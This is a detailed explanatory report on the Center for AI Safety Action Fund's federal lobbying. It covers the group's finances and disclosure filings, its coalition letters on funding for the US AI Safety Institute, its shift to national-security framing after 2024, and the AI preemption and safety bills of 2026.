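# The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's federal lobbying and advocacy in Washington

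## The organization and what its lobbying reports show

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc. (the Action Fund) is a nonprofit advocacy group in San Francisco that lobbies the US federal government on artificial intelligence. It is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research charity best known for a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Action Fund dates from July 2023, and its registration as a federal lobbying organization took effect that September 11. Its federal work since then has focused mainly on funding and legal standing for the government's AI testing body, legal provisions against catastrophic risk, and export controls on advanced AI chips.

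The CAIS Action Fund describes itself on its website as nonpartisan and says its purpose is to maintain US leadership in AI and protect against AI-related threats to national security. Its listed priorities are American leadership in AI chip manufacturing, the security of computing power, preventing malicious use, and US leadership in global cooperation on safe AI. The mission statement on its tax returns, which is closer to CAIS's language, refers to federal and state public policies that reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI.

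### People and money

Dan Hendrycks, the machine-learning researcher who runs CAIS, is also the Action Fund's president. He worked about five hours a week for it in 2024, without pay, according to the tax return reproduced on Siviq, a website of nonprofit financial data. The board had two voting members. On the same return, the Action Fund answered "no" when asked whether it was related to any other entity, though it gave CAIS's web address as its own. On paper, then, the two organizations are linked by Hendrycks and a shared name, and neither formally controls the other.

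Varun Krovi has run the organization day to day as executive director since September 2023. CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* page describes him as a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill who played a key role in shaping a risk management framework from the government's standards agency and the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. This is his employer's account, and many people worked on both, but the experience does explain why the group hired him. Lawfare's *Brian McGrail* page lists McGrail, the policy lead and senior counsel, as a former senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce. The Commerce Department contains the two agencies that matter most to the Action Fund.

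The organization started small and grew quickly. The 2023 figures below come from Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a database entry based on the organization's first tax return, and the 2024 figures come from Siviq.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Net assets at year end | $579,731 | $1,762,122 |
| Employees | 2 | 4 |

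Nearly all the 2024 revenue came from contributions, and the public copy of the return omits the donors' names. Pay and benefits accounted for $570,202 of the spending, including $293,975 for Krovi. Almost three quarters of the spending went to outsiders: $501,237 in lobbying fees, $476,914 in legal fees and $765,098 for other services. The Action Fund also reported that no contractor received more than $100,000 that year, which would mean that it spread its lobbying fees over at least six payees. Either it hired unusually many small lobbying contractors or that line of the return is wrong.

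### Why a research charity sets up a second body

CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Its donors can deduct their gifts, and in exchange the law limits its lobbying. By default, lobbying may not make up a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a phrase Congress left undefined. A charity can instead choose a numerical test, which lets it spend 20 percent of its first $500,000 of charitable expenditure and a falling share of the rest on lobbying, up to $1 million a year. Under this test, a charity that spends $5 million could spend $400,000 on lobbying. The Action Fund's outside lobbying fees alone would have exceeded that limit in 2024.

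The Action Fund is a social welfare group under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, so it may lobby without limit as long as the lobbying serves its stated purpose. Its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income, as donors to charities can. It may also take a limited part in election campaigns, which charities may not do at all, but it reported no campaign activity for 2024.

### What there is to lobby for

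Congress supports a government body in two separate steps. An authorization is a law that establishes a body or program and sets out its duties. An appropriation is the yearly law that gives it money. A later administration can easily reorganize or close a body that has funds but no statute of its own, and a body established by statute can do little until Congress funds it. Groups that want a lasting institution therefore need both laws, which go through different committees. Legislators add many authorizations to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, because Congress reliably passes it.

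The Action Fund's work repeatedly involves two Commerce Department agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and technical standards and has little power to compel anyone. It houses the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models and which the department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, so it decides which chips American companies may sell abroad and to whom.

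### How to read a lobbying report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations that employ lobbyists, and firms that lobby for clients, to register with Congress and file quarterly reports on a short form called the LD-2. Another advocacy group's *Lobbying Report* (2025) shows the standard layout, which opens with the filer's name, address and identification numbers, followed by the reporting period and boxes for marking an amended report, a final report or a quarter without lobbying.

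The Senate ID has two parts, one for the filer and one for the client. An organization that lobbies for itself is both filer and client. The Action Fund's own reports carry the ID 401107938-57445. Checking this number helps distinguish them from the reports of several AI groups with similar names, and from any report an outside firm files for the Action Fund, which would begin with the firm's number.

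An outside firm reports its income from that client on line 12. An organization with its own lobbyists reports its expenses on line 13 and marks an accounting method on line 14. Method A uses the definitions in the lobbying act. Methods B and C use tax code definitions, which also cover lobbying of state legislatures, so two organizations that do the same work in Washington can report different sums.

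The amounts are estimates. Filers round to the nearest $10,000, and for amounts below $5,000 they need only tick a box. ProPublica, which runs a searchable database of these filings, warns that some organizations include money that does not belong there, such as state lobbying or other legal work. Since January 2025, the quarterly thresholds below which no disclosure is necessary have been $3,500 for a firm and $16,000 for an organization with in-house lobbyists. ProPublica still gives the old figures of $3,000 and $13,000.

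Line 15 of the form takes a general issue code from a fixed list. The list has no code for artificial intelligence, so AI groups file under headings such as science, computers, defense or consumer issues. Line 16 is free text for the specific issues, including bill numbers. Line 17 lists the chambers of Congress and the agencies that the lobbyists contacted. Line 18 lists the lobbyists and any senior government jobs they held recently. A person counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least a fifth of the time they work for that client on lobbying, so a president who works five hours a week for the organization may never be listed.

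An early entry for the Action Fund's in-house lobbying, listed under the consumer-issues code in ProPublica's *Lobbying Arrangements*, describes the work in two short sentences, one about monitoring congressional proposals on artificial intelligence and the other about monitoring the US AI Safety Institute. The form does not show whether the Action Fund wanted the institute larger, smaller or differently run, because the law does not require filers to state a position. Filers also do not have to name the senators or officials they met, and "U.S. Senate" is a complete answer on line 17. The form has no line for results, so a bill number in a report shows only that the organization worked on the bill, even if the bill later passes. Finding out what the Action Fund asked for requires its letters, its public statements and accounts from people who attended its meetings.

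### What the Action Fund spent

According to unconfirmed figures, the Action Fund's in-house lobbying reports total $270,000 for 2024 and $310,000 for 2025. It also reportedly hired Akin Gump and Michael Best, two law firms with lobbying practices. These details still need to be checked against the quarterly filings, as do the quarterly amounts, the amount each firm reported, the agencies named, and any issue codes besides consumer issues. The annual totals are plausible for an organization of this size, and the comparisons below treat them as provisional.

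Adding the outside firms' lobbying reports to the Action Fund's own would normally count the firms' fees twice. Under filing guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, an organization with in-house lobbyists should include payments to outside firms in its reported expenses. The firms then report the same payments as income. If the $270,000 for 2024 is right and outside firms reported $100,000 of income from the Action Fund that year (an invented number), the lobbying cost $270,000, but adding the reports gives $370,000. That sum would be correct only if the Action Fund had left the firms' fees out of its own total, contrary to the guidance.

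The Action Fund's tax return does not match its federal lobbying reports. The return lists $501,237 in lobbying fees for 2024, nearly double the provisional federal total, even though the fees cover only outside contractors and the federal total should also include staff time. If both figures are right, at least $231,000 of the fees went to work that the federal reports do not cover. That work was most likely lobbying in Sacramento, since the Action Fund co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, in the same year. But the return does not separate state from federal work, and the two forms define lobbying differently, so the $231,000 is only a rough estimate. It would certainly be a mistake to quote the full $501,237 as spending in Washington.

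### The scale of it

The Center for AI Policy, a small nonprofit, also lobbied Congress on catastrophic risk. It spent $74,165 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, all of it in-house, and had three lobbyists, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress and lobbying. The Action Fund spent about as much, with a provisional 2025 total that averages $77,500 a quarter.

Other advocates of AI safeguards had more to spend. A U.S. Senate (2024) filing record, posted by Douglass Calidas, lists $230,000 of in-house expenses for the third quarter of 2024. The *Team* page of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, lists a Doug Calidas as head of government affairs, so ARI is probably the filer. If so, it spent nearly as much in three months as the Action Fund did in the year.

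The AI companies spend even more. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reported that Anthropic spent $1.1 million on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025. That is about three and a half times the Action Fund's provisional figure for all of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid outside lobbyists $490,000 and OpenAI paid them $330,000, according to a news story that the lobbying firm Mehlman Consulting reposted.

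Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) found that lobbying firms took in almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025. Three-quarters of the Action Fund's provisional total is about $232,000, or about 0.25 percent of that amount. This comparison is rough. The $92 million excludes what the big technology companies spend on their own staff, and including it would make the Action Fund's share smaller. But the $92 million may well include money spent on other issues, such as taxes or trade, because a lobbying report gives one sum for all the issues a client raised.

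Headcounts avoid that problem. For *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the House filings for mentions of AI, data centers and autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 people, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on these subjects in 2025 for more than 1,000 clients. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the lobbyist-client pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 such lobbyists and Microsoft had 63. Nvidia, the chip designer with the most obvious stake in the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, had 28. The Action Fund had four employees in total in 2024. However, Tanglis and O'Grady point out that most of the corporate lobbyists also cover other subjects, and a single mention of AI in a year's filings was enough to include someone in the count.

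## Money and legal standing for the AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute was created without a statute. President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence in October 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the institute in November as a unit of NIST. Donald Trump withdrew the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute survived only because the department chose to keep it, and its money came out of whatever NIST received each year. The Action Fund asked Congress to give the institute more money and a statute, usually as one of many signatories.

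### The first $10 million

The funding began in January 2024, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues asked appropriators for $10 million to establish the institute, according to Akin's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024), a note from one of the law firms that the Action Fund reportedly hired. Congress agreed in its fiscal 2024 spending law. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the money was for specialists in measuring what models can do and in red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), a joint research center on evaluation methods, and the institute's consortium of outside organizations. The senators' statement does not credit any outside group.

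The $10 million was a maximum, and Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent the same year. NIST therefore had to fit the new institute into a smaller budget.

### The April 2024 letter

In March 2024 the Biden administration requested an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing at NIST in fiscal 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) described the proposal as $50 million for the institute itself, but the request covered NIST's AI work more broadly.

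On April 23, more than 80 organizations urged the appropriations committees to grant it in full. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) posted their letter, whose signatories include Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, the American Civil Liberties Union, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its press release, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) listed five senders: itself, ARI, the software trade group BSA, the consumer group Public Knowledge, and CAIS.

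The charity helped lead this letter, and the Action Fund did not sign it. That is a little odd, but a joint letter costs so little that it would have used hardly any of CAIS's lobbying allowance.

The request failed. According to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo by Robusto for ARI, the Senate committee backed it in full, while the House proposed to fund NIST at $83.5 million below the administration's figure. Congress never settled the difference. In March 2025 it passed a law extending the 2024 arrangement to the end of September, which left the institute's $10 million ceiling and NIST's funding cut in place.

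### Fiscal 2026: a large increase that mostly went elsewhere

ARI organized another letter on May 15, 2025. The Senate version, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), and the House version, posted by Public Knowledge (2025), both repeat the request for $47.7 million. That figure came from the Biden administration's last budget, because the new administration had so far sent Congress one line on NIST and nothing on its AI work. Only 24 organizations signed. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had dropped out, and Anthropic had joined.

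Neither CAIS nor the Action Fund signed. The Action Fund's priorities may have changed, since it suggested that same year that the institute turn to export enforcement, or it may just have missed the deadline.

MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, announced for ARI that NIST's budget would rise from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, with up to $55 million for AI research and measurement. The totals are right, but the increase looks less impressive in the breakdown that two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), give in *NIST Budget Update*. The breakdown's figures are in millions of dollars.

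| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programs and NIST buildings | 299.8 | 340.0 | 124.8 | 299.8 |
| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Earmarks, which are projects chosen by individual members of Congress, account for $663.2 million of the $690.1 million increase. Funding for NIST's laboratories fell by $13.3 million. The institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could receive up to $10 million for the third year running. The $55 million is harder to compare with the coalition's request, because it covers NIST's continuing AI work, including the center's share, while the coalition had asked for $47.7 million on top of existing funds.

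### Fiscal 2027

The Action Fund did sign the next funding letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent to House appropriators on April 21, 2026, with 25 other signatories. They asked Congress to maintain and increase funding for NIST and CAISI but did not specify an amount.

The administration's own request would raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal. The $11 million figure comes from NIST's budget office and is slightly higher than the $10 million in the letters. The extra money would pay for testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analyzing leading Chinese models. The same request would make NIST much smaller overall by cutting $114.7 million from its laboratories.

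The House committee reported its bill on May 13. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), written for social science associations, found that the bill generally cuts science agencies less than the president proposed. It cuts NIST's laboratories slightly more than he proposed. The committee's total for NIST is still higher than the president's because it includes earmarks and a manufacturing program that the administration wanted to end.

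None of this was settled when the fiscal year began in October, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had a draft dated November 12. Stopgap funding runs out on December 11. Senator Mike Rounds, one of the four who requested the first $10 million, expects another stopgap until "sometime in February or March" (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Stopgaps generally hold agencies at existing funding levels, so the center would probably have to wait for any increase.

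### The 2024 attempt at a statute

In 2024, a Senate committee and a House committee each approved a bill to authorize the institute. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu led the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497). Both bills would have given NIST a permanent body to research AI systems and test their safety and resilience before release. The Senate bill kept the name AI Safety Institute, while the House bill called the body a center for AI reliability.

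On October 21, 2024, more than 60 organizations asked congressional leaders to merge the bills and pass the result before the end of the year. The copy posted by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) lists the Information Technology Industry Council and ARI first. The Action Fund signed under its own name but did not lead. The other signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Lockheed Martin.

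Companies had little to fear from the institute, since NIST does not regulate them. Eight days later, the trade association SIIA sent a letter on its own, *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024), which shows more clearly what they hoped to gain. SIIA wanted one federal body to be the main contact for developers of the most advanced models and to pass on guidance from the national security agencies. It worried that American companies would come to rely on Britain's better-funded institute, and that foreign governments would set the rules. It also hoped that a federal body would "preempt state legislation" that might bring onerous regulation and liability.

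The association supported the institute partly to head off state bills like California's SB 1047, which the Action Fund had co-sponsored that year. The joint letter avoids this conflict by leaving out state law. The association also opposed the ENFORCE Act, a bill to bring AI models under export licensing, and wanted Congress to give the institute time to work out a more careful approach. The institute could therefore draw support both from companies that saw it as a substitute for binding rules and from safety groups that saw it as a first step toward them.

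SIIA acknowledged that members of Congress had concerns about authorizing the institute but did not say what they were. In their 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order, which they accused of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, similarly complained in June 2025 that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". Neither statement is about the two bills, but similar views probably explain some of the resistance to them.

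Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and timing alone may explain why. The House and Senate had about two months to reconcile their different texts, and after the November election Republicans had good reason to wait for a president and a Senate majority of their own.

### What the new names changed

Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the institute would shift toward the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. FedScoop described its main role as "more or less the same".

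The center's emphasis changed. Its current duties, listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. But the center also assesses rival countries' systems for back doors and foreign influence, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A group worried about catastrophic misuse could still support most of the testing. The renaming did not give the center a statutory basis or more money.

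The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains that Trump ordered the executive branch on September 29, 2026, to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI then became CAISSI, its present name.

### The center in December 2026

Congress has not yet put the center into law. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill from Obernolte that would do so and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. He called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much stronger center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus at least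 $155 million to set up.

Obernolte is also pursuing a broader draft with Representative Lori Trahan. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it combines legal standing for the center with a three-year override of many state AI laws. The draft makes explicit a trade-off that the 2024 coalition could leave out of its letter.

The center's management has been unstable. The department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the center (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

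By November the center had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported their account and critics' fears that politics could alter or mute the center's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more money. It receives $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

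### The Action Fund's share of the credit

The center's funding ceiling was $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. The first of these budgets preceded the coalition's first funding letter. CAIS helped lead a request for far more before the fiscal 2025 budget, and neither CAIS nor the Action Fund signed a letter for fiscal 2026. There is no sign that either organization affected the amount, though three budgets are too few to prove that the letters had no effect, and support from business may have helped the center survive the change of president.

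The Action Fund played a small part in these letters. It was one of more than 60 signatories in October 2024 and one of 26 in April 2026, and it headed neither list. A congressional leader unmoved by Amazon, Google and Microsoft is unlikely to have changed course because of one more signature from a group with four employees. CAIS has a better claim to credit for the April 2024 letter, since collecting more than 80 signatures from groups that rarely agree takes work, but Congress refused the letter's request.

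Private meetings could have mattered more than the letters. The Action Fund disclosed that it was monitoring the institute, and its staff may have persuaded individual offices without leaving a public record. But if any advocacy group deserves credit for keeping NIST's AI budget on the agenda, ARI has a stronger claim than the Action Fund, because it led or helped lead all four of these efforts. Even ARI did not get the center more than $10 million in funding.

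## Catastrophic-risk provisions and the change of message after the 2024 election

The Action Fund's own statements are better evidence of its reasons than a joint letter about NIST's budget, which has to suit every signatory. In 2024 the group shared CAIS's language of danger to society as a whole. From March 2025 it wrote mainly about national security and the race with China.

### Washington before the election

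On July 24, 2024, CAIS held a reception on Capitol Hill to launch itself and the Action Fund in Washington, ten months after the Action Fund had registered to lobby. Washington AI Network's *Center for AI Safety hosts DC launch event* (2024) described CAIS's mission as promoting policies that "reduce societal-scale risks from AI". More than 100 people came. Representative French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, gave the opening remarks, and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, discussed Congress's approach to AI. Hendrycks then joined a panel with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who sat on CAIS's board.

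Hill was the only Republican officeholder in that account. The notable guests included four Democratic representatives and the chiefs of staff of three Democratic senators. Less than four months later, Republicans won the White House and the Senate and kept the House, so the Action Fund now had to persuade people who mostly had not attended.

The Action Fund's main public campaign of 2024 was for SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to follow written safety plans, report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

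The Action Fund reportedly sent congressional offices 15 proposals for defense and spending bills, but neither the number nor the contents are confirmed. In its newsletter's review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2024) mentioned conference socials and meetings with senators and House members of both parties, but not the 15 proposals.

In the same review, CAIS credits the Action Fund with winning the AI Safety Institute's first $10 million by organizing a bipartisan congressional letter. CAIS's statement is the only evidence for this, as the senators who announced the money credited no outside group. The claim is plausible, because lobbyists often draft such letters for members to sign.

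The defense law for fiscal 2025 contained some provisions on AI risk. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* listed a clause on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons and another creating an AI Security Center to help protect national security systems. The Center for AI Policy wanted the next defense law to address the dangers of malfunctioning AI as well as AI in enemy hands. Either clause could match one of the Action Fund's proposals, but there is no way to tell without the list of those proposals.

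Congress had little interest in describing AI risks as catastrophic. The House's bipartisan AI task force published a 273-page report in December 2024 that used the word "catastrophic" once, in a footnote, as the Center for AI Policy complained in *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety*. CAIS was already adjusting its message. In its year-end review, it still gave its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks", but also wrote that it hoped to cooperate with Trump's team in protecting the country from AI.

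### A new platform in March 2025

In March 2025 Hendrycks published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Krovi endorsed it in a Center for AI Safety Action Fund statement on March 6, calling it "a call to action" that policymakers must carry out.

The paper's strategy has three parts. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and weaponizable AI capabilities away from rogue actors. Competitiveness means, above all, making more AI chips in the United States. Deterrence rests on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an analogue of nuclear deterrence in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

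The White House had meanwhile asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and the Action Fund organized its reply around the same pillars. In its March 18 summary, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, the Action Fund urged the United States to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology". The table compares each request with the plan that the White House released on July 23.

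| Action Fund's request | Action Plan |
|---|---|
| **Nonproliferation** | |
| Strong chip export controls and better enforcement | More enforcement, with help from intelligence agencies |
| Mandatory location verification for advanced chips | A recommendation to explore it |
| Licensing and notification for export-controlled chips | No comparable new system |
| Possibly moving the AI Safety Institute to export enforcement | The institute, by then CAISI, stays on model evaluation |
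| **Deterrence** | |
| More intelligence on foreign frontier AI | The same |
| Offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals' risky projects | Defensive cybersecurity measures only |
| Stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers | Evaluations in partnership with developers, with no new duty to report |
| **Competitiveness** | |
| Faster domestic chip production | The same, with fewer conditions on subsidies |
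| Easier immigration for top AI talent | Nothing |
| Guaranteed drone and robotics supply chains | Talks with industry about supply problems |

Three of the ten requests match closely and two match in part, but each of the five is weak evidence of influence. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the plan drew on more than 10,000 public comments, and many other groups supported export enforcement and domestic chip production. Even location verification, the most distinctive item, had supporters at several think tanks.

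The two documents also differ in their general approach to chips, which the Action Fund mainly wanted to restrict. The administration had already withdrawn Biden's worldwide chip export framework, and the plan made actively promoting American AI abroad official policy, as the national security think tank CNAS (2025) observed.

The plan left out the one request that would have put a new duty on American AI developers. But it assigned CAISI to test leading models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, so a Republican White House could still include concerns about large-scale harm in its policy if they were presented as a matter of national security.

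Other safety groups had reached the same conclusion. In its own reply, ARI (2025) quoted Trump's order on "America's AI dominance" while asking for powerful systems to stay under human control. The Center for AI Policy opened its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) by agreeing with the White House about American leadership, then warned that today's AI is "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". Both groups borrowed the administration's language, but the Action Fund went further and adopted a whole strategy built on rivalry between states.

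On April 29, 2025, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund joined the coalition behind the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP). Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, lead the project, which aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. In *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, the Action Fund promises support for "bold, responsible investments" in AI and computing that also protect national security, but it does not request a safety rule. Joining required very little of the Action Fund and gave it a friendly connection to Rounds, an early supporter of funding for the AI Safety Institute. Still, the coalition's goal of faster AI-driven research fits oddly with the parent charity's warning of extinction.

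### The requests aimed at catastrophe

The Action Fund never dropped its requests for rules on AI models, though it did little to advertise them. Its undated *Action Fund Policy Priorities* page lists three under the heading of preventing malicious use: safeguards, whistleblower protection and know-your-customer reporting. The page probably dates from between mid-2024 and mid-2025, since it refers to an international network of AI safety institutes and uses the American institute's old name. The fourth request, for reporting by developers, appears in the reply to the White House.

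On safeguards, the Action Fund asks only for "robust measures to mitigate national security risks", without specifying the measures or who should take them. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in December 2024, was more specific and would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most advanced models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers. The bill expired within weeks. Its title was an early example of presenting a catastrophic-risk provision in terms of national strength.

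The whistleblower request is for policies that encourage people to disclose AI-related security threats and protect them from retaliation. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report security vulnerabilities or violations of law. Existing protection has gaps because much of what worries AI researchers is not illegal. A coalition letter posted by Transparency International U.S. (2025) cites the death of a teenager in a case where OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs. The coalition argues that no employee would have had legal protection for taking such concerns outside the company.

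The Action Fund wants companies that provide advanced AI models to face reporting requirements like the know-your-customer rules in banking, which require banks to verify who their clients are. The purpose is presumably to prevent would-be attackers from using a model anonymously. No prominent bill in Congress seems to match this proposal. The nearest federal measure is a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that would have made cloud companies verify their foreign customers. That rule covered rented computing power, but someone can misuse a finished model without renting much of it.

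Through developer reporting, the government would learn what new models can do and what risks they carry. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would go well beyond reporting by requiring developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over information about their models.

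The Center for AI Safety Action Fund published six posts between March 2025 and March 2026, and the only bill it endorsed in them was the Chip Security Act. It may have let sponsors of other bills use its name in their press releases, but it has no known endorsement of Romney's, Grassley's or Hawley's bill. That is a weak record on three of its listed priorities. The posts give little sign that the group wants whistleblower protection.

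### Preemption and the bills of autumn 2026

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters for catastrophic risk because states have gone further than Congress. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) cites a September 2025 California law that requires frontier developers to adopt transparency, safety and accountability measures. It also reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

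The AI Action Plan brought back a milder version of the Senate's ban within weeks. Demand Progress' *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025) objected to a clause that could deny states federal money because of their "AI regulatory climate", and more than 140 groups asked Trump to reject it. The Action Fund took no known position on the ban or the clause, although it had helped write the kind of state law that both would discourage.

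In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would override state laws for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The Action Fund has no known position on this draft either.

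The Senate became interested after a summer of AI-related cyberattacks. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relayed a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill, largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears of losing control of AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. On September 15, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

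The Action Fund took a public position the next day, as one of 20 organizations that signed a letter to Senate leaders, posted by ARI (2026), on what any federal framework must contain. The signatories wanted binding standards set by the government instead of the companies, and mandatory audits by independent bodies. They also insisted that states stay free to pass stricter rules. They called whistleblower protection worthwhile but did not include it in the minimum. The letter does not name a bill, but its terms would support the power to block models in the draft that Stan described and conflict with that draft's override of state law.

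The Action Fund's co-signatories had changed since October 2024, when it signed a letter about the AI Safety Institute alongside the big AI companies. This time they included Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted" to set the rules for public safety. A small group that signs such a statement risks losing those companies' support, which it may want for the next budget letter.

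The Senate talks stalled within two weeks. On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. On November 19, Representatives Whitesides, Moran and Beyer started a bipartisan caucus to promote AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026). The Action Fund has no known role in the caucus.

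### New words or new aims?

One explanation for the change is that the Action Fund restated its old aims for a new audience. Its continued use of the old language alongside the new supports this. In February 2026, the group's team page still referred to minimizing AI's "global-scale risks". On its home page in July 2026, the group described its purpose in terms of US leadership and national security, then asked donors for money to "reduce global-scale risk from artificial intelligence". It apparently described the same work differently to legislators and donors. Its requests on safeguards, whistleblowers, customers and reporting also all have counterparts in SB 1047.

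The interest in chips also began before the election. CAIS held a workshop on governing computing power in August 2024, and 14 of the 20 participants were professors who specialized in hardware security. Trump's victory probably still helps explain why the Action Fund put chips first.

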